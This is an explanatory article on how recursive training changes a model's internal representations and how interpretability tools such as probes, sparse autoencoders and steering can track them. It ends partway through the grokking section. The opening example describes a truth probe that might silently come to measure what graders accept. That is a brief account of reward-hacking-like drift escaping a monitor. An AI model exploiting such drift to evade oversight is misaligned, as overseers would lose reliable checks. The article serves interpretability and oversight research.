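# How internal representations change in recursively trained AI, and how interpretability can track them

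## What recursive training is and how a model's internal representations are read

Recursive training is any training in which the output of an AI model, or of the model before it, helps shape the next model. Its effect on a model's internals is hard to foresee because nobody designs those internals directly. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a model has learned by studying its internal activity as well as its answers. Researchers usually fit its tools to one finished model,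 but recursive training keeps replacing that model.

Suppose a company wants a warning whenever its language model writes something false while the model's internal activity still marks the statement as false. Engineers run a few thousand true and false statements through the model, record its internal activity, and fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two sets. The probe classifies 95% of new statements correctly. The company then trains a second version of the model, partly on answers the first version wrote, and someone applies the old probe to it. The probe still outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every statement, but nobody knows what the number now measures. The new model may encode truth just as the old one did. It may encode truth in another place, so that the probe now measures something unrelated. Or the activity the probe measures may now encode what a grader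 would accept, which agrees with truth on nearly all the old test statements but differs in the few cases where a warning would matter. If the engineers rerun the old test, they will notice if the probe's output has become unrelated to truth, but they could easily miss a switch from truth to what graders accept.

### What passes from one model to the next

People use "recursive" for at least three arrangements, which differ in what passes from one model to the next: text, weights, or engineering work.

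In recursive training through text, a developer trains a new model on writing that an older model produced. Developers do this deliberately because a strong model can write worked solutions faster than people can. It also happens by accident when a web crawl collects machine-written pages. Each step in this chain of models is called a generation. If each generation learns only from the one before, rare material can disappear, an effect known as model collapse. The new model only has to share text with the older one, so it may have a different architecture and size and start from its own random weights.

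Weights are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and a large model has billions of them. Training changes the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. When a developer trains an existing model further, the new round starts from that model's weights. Rounds are recursive when the model's own answers supply the training signal. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes one form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which accounts for many recent gains in coding and mathematics. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. When an attempt succeeds, training adjusts the weights to make the model produce more text like it, and the adjusted model makes the next batch of attempts. The article is an opinion piece that mainly argues that progress on checkable tasks need not carry over to the rest of what self-improvement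 would take, but its description of the loop does not depend on that argument.

Whether a model inherits its predecessor's weights or only its text affects how its internals can be read. A model that starts from its predecessor's weights also starts with the same internal coordinates, so an old probe may still work. A model trained only on its predecessor's text may share no coordinates with it. If the two models differ in width, the old probe has the wrong number of entries and will not run. If they have the same width but different random starting weights, the seventeenth number in one model's internal activity has no particular relation to the seventeenth number in the other's. Many experiments mix the two arrangements, for instance by fine-tuning the same base model afresh on each new generation's text.

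AI systems can contribute engineering work to the next model by writing the code, running the experiments or choosing the settings that people use to build it. The next model need not be trained on its predecessor's text or reuse its weights.

Most of the current figures on this third arrangement concern Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Its June 2026 statement, *When AI builds itself*, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025, but that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a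 human supervises. None of the work that Anthropic measured ran without a human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with the company's internal data and staff for about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and it cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain. METR takes no payment for such work,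 as NDTV notes in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check a good part of the conclusion.

These figures measure who does the work and don't show how a model's representations change. A model built entirely by AI agents could have the same internal structure as one built by people, or a very different one, and the share of merged code would be the same either way. The third arrangement does affect how quickly new versions arrive. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models from METR's assessment, whose training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October. Anyone who had fitted a tool to the July model would have had two more models to check by the end of October.

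### Activations, features and superposition

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new version of it from the old version and the lists for surrounding tokens. These lists are called activations. In a model with a width of 4,096, the activation at a given layer and token is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Activations change with the input, while the model's weights change only during training. A representation is a pattern in the activations that encodes something about the model's input or task.

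Researchers began by reading activations one neuron at a time. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 on recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, that found single neurons tracking quotation marks, line length or brackets, though nobody had trained the networks to have such neurons. This approach did not generalise, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several kinds of input with no evident connection. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. An alternative view goes back at least to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton argued that a network can spread a concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts.

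On that view, the natural unit is a direction in activation space. A feature is a property that the model encodes, such as "this text is in French" or "this statement is false". Researchers usually take a feature to correspond to a direction v, a list of numbers as long as the activation. To measure how strongly the feature is active, they compute the dot product a · v by multiplying the activation a and the direction v entry by entry and adding up the products. A neuron corresponds to a direction with a single non-zero entry.

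Directions also explain why single neurons look so muddled. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once, which is called superposition. For example, a plane can hold three features whose directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two directions is −0.5. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, so treating negative readings as zero recovers the right answer. When two features are active at strength 1, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1, so the readings still identify the right features but understate their strength. This interference stays small as long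 as features seldom occur together.

Barez and colleagues count features as directions and superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Both ideas are working assumptions with a good deal of support, but some representations may not fit them.

### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for the direction that belongs to a property someone has named in advance. The researcher collects inputs with known labels, records the activation for each at a chosen layer, and fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that

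p = σ(w · a + b)

comes out close to 1 for inputs that have the property and close to 0 for the others. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1: it turns 0 into 0.5, large positive numbers into nearly 1 and large negative ones into nearly 0. The model itself does not change during any of this. The researcher trains only w and b, then checks the probe on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

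Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, and a truth probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A true statement produces the activation (1.5, 0.5). The sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, which σ converts to a probability of 0.88, so the probe classifies the statement as probably true. A false statement produces (0.2, 1.0), which gives a sum of −1.1 and a probability of 0.25.

If another round of training rotates the whole plane by a quarter turn and changes nothing else, the true statement now produces (−0.5, 1.5) and the false one (−1.0, 0.2). The old probe gives them 0.05 and 0.06. It classifies both as false, with more confidence than before, and neither number on its own reveals the error. The model still has all the information, since a probe with w = (1, 2) and the same offset returns 0.88 and 0.25 again. Real training does not rotate a space so neatly, but the example shows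 how a probe can stop working even when the model keeps everything the probe used to read.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can track only a property that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits activations into parts first, and people then work out what the parts represent. Sharkey and colleagues describe probing as finding components for given roles, and the SAE approach as finding roles for given components. SAEs are appealing for a model that training keeps changing, because a new version may contain something that nobody has a label for yet.

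An SAE is a small network of its own, which researchers train on millions of activations from the model under study. It has two steps:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

In the first step the SAE turns the activation a into a much longer list f. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the second it tries to rebuild the activation from that list, and â is its attempt. Each column of the matrix W₂ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and the matching number in f gives the strength at which that latent is active. For an activation of 4,096 numbers the dictionary might hold 65,000 latents. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss small, averaged over all the activations:

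L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so it penalizes lost information. The second adds up the strengths of all the latents, which penalizes descriptions that use many of them. Because ReLU has removed the negative values, this sum is small only when most strengths are zero or close to it. The researcher picks λ, which sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If λ is too high, the SAE uses only a handful of latents for each activation and reconstructs it poorly. If λ is too low, the reconstruction is excellent, but so many latents are active at once that the result is no easier to read than the neurons were. Researchers also hold every column of W₂ at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making the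 latents any sparser. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each activation.

The sparsity term assumes superposition. If only a few features are active on any one input, a short description in terms of the right directions should exist, and penalizing longer descriptions may lead training to it. The loss does not require a latent to match a human concept or anything the model uses. People label the latents later, usually after reading the passages that activate each one most strongly.

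By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, SAEs were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. The same survey lists several ways they fail. Some latents never activate, while others duplicate one another, split one property into several, or absorb part of a neighbouring one. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can also learn different dictionaries from the same model. This instability makes it hard to compare versions of a model, because if a researcher fits one SAE to the old version and another to the new one, any differences between the dictionaries may come from the SAEs. Crosscoders are meant to avoid this problem by learning one shared dictionary from both versions at once.

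### Steering as a causal test

Probes and SAEs both work by observation. Steering is an intervention. The researcher takes a direction v, from either tool or from the average difference between two sets of activations, and adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model is running:

a′ = a + αv

The later layers then process a′ as they would any other activation. Suppose v is a candidate for the feature "the text is in French". If adding v turns English output into French, and adding a random direction of the same length does not, then the later layers respond to v as expected if the label is right. Researchers can also do the reverse by subtracting (a · v)v from a, where v has length 1. This removes the activation's component along v, and they then check whether the model can still write French when asked.

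Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and erasing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A direction can pass one test and fail the other, for example when the model has a second way to produce the same output. If α is large enough, adding almost any direction will disturb the output. It may also move the activation outside the range that real inputs produce, where the model's response is weak evidence of how it normally works.

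### Present, findable, used

Reports of interpretability results often conflate three claims about a property: that the activations contain information about it, that a tool can find that information, and that the model uses it.

Presence is the weakest of them. The activations in an early layer still hold more or less the whole input, so anything that follows from the input is present there in the way a message is present in an encrypted file. Whether a tool can find the information depends on the tool as much as on the model. A linear probe's failure does not prove that the information is missing, because the researcher may have probed the wrong layer, or the model may encode the property as something other than a direction. Success can also mislead, because a flexible enough probe may learn the task on its own from its training examples. Researchers can check for this with a control task,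 in which they give words random labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its score reflects its own capacity to memorise.

The claim that a model uses a piece of information matters most for safety, and a probe alone cannot establish it. Sharkey and colleagues write that probes detect correlations in hidden activations, not causal variables. Their review also mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A probe for fin shape might succeed inside such a model, and a researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model recognises fish by their fins. Probing studies found many kinds of information in language models between 2016 and 2019, and Barez and colleagues similarly warn that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude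 from its presence. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe a resulting change in behaviour.

All three can change independently when training continues. Another round may move a direction without changing how the model uses it, as in the toy example. It may also leave the direction in place while the later layers stop using it. An old probe would then be as accurate on the new version as before, so its accuracy would not reveal the change, but steering might.

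### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have used several methods to study how representations change, some much closer to recursive training than others. Theory can establish which internal differences a training objective allows, but not which of them a given run will produce. Experiments on networks small enough to analyze completely can show how a mechanism forms and what causes it to form, but the same thing may not happen in a large language model. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, let researchers follow features as they appear and move in real language models, within a single run on ordinary text. Comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning cover one round of training, and researchers using them have difficulty telling a new feature from an old one that has moved.

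Experiments on recursion in the strict sense train one model on another's output and test what the second has inherited. They can show that something was passed on, but they can show where it is in the model only if researchers examine the internals. The most direct evidence of how representations change comes from measuring the internals over several rounds of training, but few such measurements exist. Tests that apply one version's monitor to the next show whether that monitor still works, which engineers need to know, but they may not explain why. Developers' own reports are the only source on the most widely used models, and outsiders can seldom repeat their measurements.

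## Theory: why the training objective does not determine the internal structure

Developers train a network by lowering its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones they want. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the training program takes a small random batch of examples and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss on that batch. The loss on the data depends on the weights only through the outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs in very different ways.

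### Different weights, same outputs

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁), the second computes ReLU(x₂), and the output is the first minus the second:

y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

Exchanging the two hidden units, together with all their connections, does not change the output for any input. The first unit now computes ReLU(x₂) and has an output weight of −1, while the second computes ReLU(x₁) and has an output weight of 1. The two versions therefore fit any training data equally well. But anyone who had been using the first unit's activity as a measure of x₁ would now be measuring x₂. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits.

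Linear layers allow more than reordering. Suppose a network has no ReLU and computes h = W₁x and then y = W₂h. Choose any invertible square matrix M of the right size, multiply W₁ by it, and undo it in the next layer:

y = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The outputs stay the same, but the hidden activation is now Mh instead of h. If M adds the second hidden number to the first, an activation of (3, 1) becomes (4, 1), and the next layer undoes this by subtracting the 1. A probe with weights (1, 0) used to return 3 but now returns 4, which mixes two properties. A refitted probe with weights (1, −1) returns 3 again.

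A nonlinear step such as ReLU between the layers rules out most choices of M. Reordering the units still leaves the outputs unchanged, as does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Some nonlinear networks allow other changes too. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that stores several features in a plane, and rotating all the feature directions together does not change its loss. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which limits rescaling but not reordering or rotation, since neither changes the overall size of the weights. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when different parameters produce the same outputs, because no amount of data can show which parameters are right.

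In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) points out that two networks with equally low loss may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm training happened to find. Levine cites results by Zhang and colleagues showing that large networks reach zero training error even when researchers replace the labels with pure noise, and that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. A network can therefore have a low training loss without having learned anything general. Even networks that learn the multiplication table of the same finite group use different algebraic components from one random seed to the next.

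The training objective allows a huge number of solutions, and the path training takes through weight space determines which one a network reaches. Theorists understand this path best in networks simple enough to solve exactly.

### Strong correlations before weak ones

A deep linear network is a stack of linear layers with no nonlinearity between them. The layers multiply into a single matrix, so depth doesn't expand what the network can compute, but the weights still change in a complicated way during training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved for these changes in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns called modes, each with a strength s. In data about living things, for example, a strong mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one birds from fish.

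Let a be the strength of the connection from one input mode into the hidden layer, and b the strength of the connection from there to the output. The network has learned the mode when the product u = ab reaches s. If a and b start out small and equal, gradient descent with small steps gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The growth of u is proportional to u itself, so it is very slow near zero, speeds up, and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s.

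With τ = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and a mode of strength 1 at time 3.45. The stronger mode goes from 10% to 90% learned between times 0.76 and 1.31, while the weaker one only reaches 10% at 2.35. The squared error begins near 17 (4² + 1²), drops steeply to about 1, stays almost flat, and then falls towards zero. The loss curve therefore shows a plateau followed by a sudden improvement, even though the data and learning rate are constant.

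In this solution, the data determine the strength of each mode and hence the order of learning, but the starting weights determine where the network stores each correlation. Saxe and colleagues start each mode along its own direction in the hidden layer. Any set of orthogonal directions will do, and training never moves a mode off its direction. A probe depends on where the correlations are stored, so it depends on the starting weights.

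A hidden layer with fewer units than there are modes keeps only the strongest modes. All the other resting points are saddle points, from which the loss can still fall. A small change in the data can therefore swap one mode for another. For example, a network with two hidden units, trained on data with modes of strength 4, 1.1 and 1.0, keeps the first two. If the next dataset lowers the second mode's strength to 0.9, a network trained to convergence on it keeps the first and third instead.

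These results assume uncorrelated inputs and special starting weights. In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed the formula fairly closely. So did a nonlinear network on the same artificial task, though Saxe and colleagues warn that the nonlinear network's agreement probably depends on the problem. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), linear networks also reproduce, at least qualitatively, how children learn broad categories before finer ones.

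### Simple statistics first

Nobody can solve the equations for larger, nonlinear networks, but experiments have found a similar order. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same network from the same starting weights on three imitations of that set. The crudest matched only the mean and covariance of each class, which are the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. The other two came from image generators and captured progressively more detail. The researchers tested every network on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on real images, so nothing in the photographs beyond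 means and covariances had affected accuracy by then. For the better imitations, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

They could also follow the process exactly in a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two classes. Its weights first line up with the difference between the class means, then turn towards the best classifier that uses both means and covariances, and only later reflect higher-order structure.

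In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training networks on real data and testing them during training on doctored data. In one test, they shifted the pixels of images from one class until their mean and covariance matched those of another class. A network that relies on those statistics should assign the doctored images to the second class, even though a person would still recognise the first. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network did so for more than 40% of the images, compared with 10% expected from guessing. This sensitivity had mostly gone by the end of training.

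The same researchers tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, on two kinds of artificial text. In the first, each token appeared at random with its usual overall frequency. In the second, each token depended only on the one before it. Loss on both kinds reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for the first kind than for the second. It then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again, probably because the models had learned to pick up the statistics of a passage while processing it. Across up to ten training runs for each of the smaller models, the random seed made very little difference to the loss curves. The order in which networks learn such statistics seems much more reproducible than the directions in which they store them, though these tests measured only behaviour.

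*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) extends the finding to networks that generate images. The reason for it is less settled. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, tend to be simple. The two explanations are hard to tell apart on ordinary data, but they could lead to different predictions under recursive training. If an older model keeps repeating an elaborate phrase or argument, that pattern is both complex and common. The next model would learn it early if networks favour frequent patterns, but not if they favour simple ones. Self-consuming training also changes the simple statistics themselves, for instance by shrinking the variance of the data.

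### Singular learning theory

Work on staged learning describes the order in which a network learns things. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, addresses the tradeoff between a simple solution that fits the data slightly worse and a complex one that fits better. It measures a solution's complexity by how much the weights can change before the loss gets noticeably worse, and a solution that tolerates more change counts as simpler.

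Let w* be a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks as a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), defined in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023). The full formula there also has a logarithmic factor, which equals 1 in the simplest cases. The paper illustrates λ with two losses that each depend on two weights. For w₁² + w₂², a round bowl, λ is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the volume is proportional to 0.0001 in the first case and to 0.1 in the second, so low-loss weights take up far more space around the second minimum. For a bowl-shaped loss in d weights, λ is d/2. In neural networks it is usually smaller, because many changes to the weights do not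 change the outputs. Models with this kind of redundancy are called singular.

The coefficient matters because of what it implies for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It starts with a probability for every possible set and, after seeing n samples, multiplies each probability by exp(−nL), where L is the average loss of those weights on the samples. To find how much probability a whole region of weights ends up with, one adds up these products across the region. Only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the local minimum contribute much, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The total is therefore roughly exp(−nL) × n^(−λ), with L now standing for the loss at the minimum. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this total:

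F ≈ nL + λ log n

The formula uses the natural logarithm and omits smaller terms. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. The penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n, so more data shifts the balance towards complex solutions that fit better.

Suppose solution A has a learning coefficient of 5 and solution B one of 50, and that A's loss is higher by 0.01. The difference in free energy is

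F(A) − F(B) ≈ 0.01n − 45 log n

With 10,000 samples this is about −314, so A has nearly all the probability. The difference reaches zero at just over 48,500 samples. The odds are about 150 to 1 in favour of A at 48,000 samples and about 55 to 1 in favour of B at 49,000. With 2% more data, a different internal structure becomes the more probable one, even if none of the added samples is unusual.

Changing the content of the data can have the same effect. With 50,000 samples and a loss gap of 0.01, the learner favours B. If the new data contain fewer of the cases that A gets wrong, and the gap shrinks to 0.009, it favours A by a wide margin. A predecessor's output might well under-represent such cases, so recursive training could return a model to the simpler structure even if the amount of text stayed the same.

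Chen and colleagues observed a switch of this kind in their toy network, which has to store six features in a plane. One solution represents five features as the corners of a regular pentagon and drops the sixth. Another arranges all six as a hexagon. The pentagon has a learning coefficient of 7 and the hexagon 8.5, but the hexagon's loss is about 30% lower. The free-energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 training samples. When they sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. At the switch, a sixth feature appears and the angle between neighbouring directions changes from 72 to 60 degrees, so the angles between the existing features change too.

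Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by disturbing the trained network. Starting from the trained weights w*, they add random noise at each step while gradient descent on the data and a pull back towards w* keep the weights nearby. Then they compare the average loss of the disturbed networks with the original loss:

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average disturbed loss − original loss)

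With n = 10,000, the factor n/log n is about 1,086, so an average loss increase of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 22. If the loss barely rises, many nearby parameter settings perform almost as well as the solution, and the estimate is low.

The estimates agreed well with known values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. Hardly any other large network has a known true value, so elsewhere the researchers compare estimates between similar models. Chen and colleagues got impossible negative values for some solutions unless they tuned the estimator's settings further. Researchers have since used the estimator to detect changes during the training of small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. But the coefficient measures a structure's complexity without identifying the structure. In the six-feature network, the hexagon has the same coefficient,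 8.5, as a variant of the pentagon with one more fixed bias. Reordering or rotating a network also leaves the coefficient unchanged, so researchers can't use it to detect when such a change has left an old probe pointing in the wrong direction.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The free-energy formula describes Bayesian sampling, but large networks are trained by gradient descent. The formula compares all regions of weight space at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) also leaves open whether an extended version of that geometry could explain how SGD moves among near-optimal weights.

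In the six-feature network, Chen and colleagues never saw the switch from pentagon to hexagon during SGD training, although it was the clearest transition in their Bayesian samples. They write that there is no necessary relation between Bayesian transitions and transitions during training. High-loss regions may separate the two solutions, or the switch may be very unlikely at any single step. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) has a similar problem, because its Bayesian theory matches ordinary training only after the researchers discard runs that got stuck in poor local minima.

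One reply is that SGD is also noisy, because each step uses a different random batch. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) argues that with small steps and small batches, SGD approximates a process whose long-run distribution is a version of the Bayesian one. The argument requires noise that varies slowly as the weights change and is about equally strong in every direction. Real batch noise has more structure than that, as *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) acknowledges when it makes a similar comparison. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) instead builds a free energy from the dynamics of SGD. One term reflects those dynamics and the other counts equivalent weight settings, so the amount of room around a solution still affects the outcome but no longer determines it alone.

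Experiments also give the theory some support. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum (a setting that carries part of each step over into the next), the estimated coefficient went down and accuracy on new images went up. Training loss could not be used to distinguish most of these runs because it reached zero. The lower coefficient is what one would expect if noisier training favours solutions with more room around them. In the six-feature network, SGD paused at solutions from the same family of polygons that appear in the Bayesian analysis, and the loss went down as the estimated coefficient went up. The researchers had started many of those runs near a poor solution to make transitions easier to see. They conjecture that each transition in SGD training has a Bayesian counterpart, but not the reverse. *Stagewise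 Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to stages in SGD training.

We can still predict that strong, simple regularities should appear before weak, complex ones, and that a gradual change in the data may produce an abrupt change in structure. But predicting a particular switch requires a list of the competing solutions with their losses and coefficients. Chen and colleagues made such a list for six features in a plane, and even this small case had 18 families of solutions. Nobody has a list for a language model, so engineers cannot use the theory to predict which features the next version will contain or when in training they will appear.

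### What recursion adds

In recursive training, inherited weights and data that earlier models helped to create can each carry a difference from one round into the next.

In deep linear networks, a difference in the starting weights can persist through training. Saxe and colleagues found that a² − b² stays constant while the product of the connection strengths, ab, grows towards the mode's strength, s. Suppose two networks learn a mode of strength 2. One starts with unequal connections and ends at a = 2 and b = 1, while the other starts with equal connections and ends with both at about 1.41. Their outputs are identical. If the next round's data raise the strength to 6, the first network moves to about 2.77 and 2.16, and the second to about 2.45 and 2.45. The outputs match again, but a² − b² is still 3 in the first network and 0 in the second, and it would stay so for any number of rounds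 under the same idealised training.

This difference would be lost if a new model were trained from scratch only on its predecessor's text, since both networks would write the same text. Differences that affect behaviour can be passed on through text, because two models that agree on all their training data may still answer new questions differently. Once those answers become training data, the models' successors learn from different examples, which reinforce whatever solution the first run happened to find.

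How early such differences become fixed is something experimenters can test by forking a training run. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same images in a different random order and with different random alterations such as crops. They then blended the two final sets of weights, W and W′, in 30 different proportions and measured the error E of each blend:

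barrier = max over α of E(αW + (1 − α)W′) − ½[E(W) + E(W′)]

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, meaning that the error barely rises along a straight line between their weights. The researchers treated a network as stable if the barrier was below two percentage points.

When the copies split at the very start, all but the smallest network had large barriers. Some blends did no better than random guessing, even though both copies had started with identical weights. When the split came later, the networks became stable. On CIFAR-10, this took 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it took 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a full-length run after every split. The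 results were indistinguishable. The survey *Model Merging* (2026) restates the finding that, after this early period, the outcome belongs to a fixed, linearly connected region.

Two networks can have a barrier between them even when they have learned the same thing. The pair with exchanged hidden units, described earlier, computes the same function, but averaging their weights cancels the output weights of 1 and −1, so the averaged network returns zero for every input. A probe trained on one network and reused on the other fails whether the networks learned different things or only arranged the same units differently. The absence of a barrier suggests that two networks share their internal coordinates, but error rates alone cannot confirm it.

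If these results carry over to recursive training, inherited weights should make successive models easier to track. A model that starts from its predecessor's weights is already well past the unstable period, while a model trained from scratch goes through it again and could end in a different region even with the same data. Frankle and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter in which small networks with the same starting weights stayed connected after training on entirely separate sets of handwritten digits. New examples therefore need not break the connection, at least when they are the same kind as the old ones. But a new round of recursive training can change both the kind of data and the objective, which may push a model out of a region it would stay in if only the order of its examples changed.

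## Experiments on small models: structures that form unseen, differ or disappear

If a network is small enough and its task simple enough, researchers can work out the whole mechanism and see which of the many possible structures training has produced. A common task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with 12 numbers, 4 + 11 = 3. Most of these experiments follow a single training run, so any conclusions about recursive training have to be inferred. Two come closer to recursive training, one by retraining a finished network on less data and the other by training a network to copy another network's output.

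### A mechanism that forms before test accuracy improves

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on random parts of tables of arithmetic operations and tested them on the remaining entries. Each number appeared only as an abstract symbol, so the network had to infer even the order of the numbers from the table. With half the table for division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out entries barely improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. Researchers now call this kind of late generalisation "grokking".

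Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network before it generalizes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using about 3,830 (30%) of the 12,769 possible sums. They trained it for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so weights stay large only if they keep lowering the loss. The network soon fitted its training examples perfectly, but it failed on new sums until around epoch 10,000.

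The finished network adds numbers by rotation. The same procedure works with 12 numbers, spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle. To add 4 and 11, the network first represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle:

4 is at 120°, or (−0.50, 0.87)

11 is at 330°, or (0.87, −0.50)

It then combines these values using the standard identities for the cosine and sine of a sum:

cos(120° + 330°) = (−0.50)(0.87) − (0.87)(−0.50) = 0

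sin(120° + 330°) = (0.87)(0.87) + (−0.50)(−0.50) ≈ 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 belong to 90 degrees, which is the position of 3. In the last step, the network scores every possible answer c by how close its angle is to that of the sum:

score(c) = cos(sum) × cos(30°c) + sin(sum) × sin(30°c)

In the 12-number example, the answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 for a clear distinction. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles with different spacings and adds up the scores. In the 12-number example, adding a second circle with steps of 150 degrees gives 3 a total of 2 and every other answer 1 or less. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed had five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times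 the smallest possible step. They call these multiples its key frequencies.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's activity. Five circles need ten directions in the last hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each circle. When they kept only those ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed only those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

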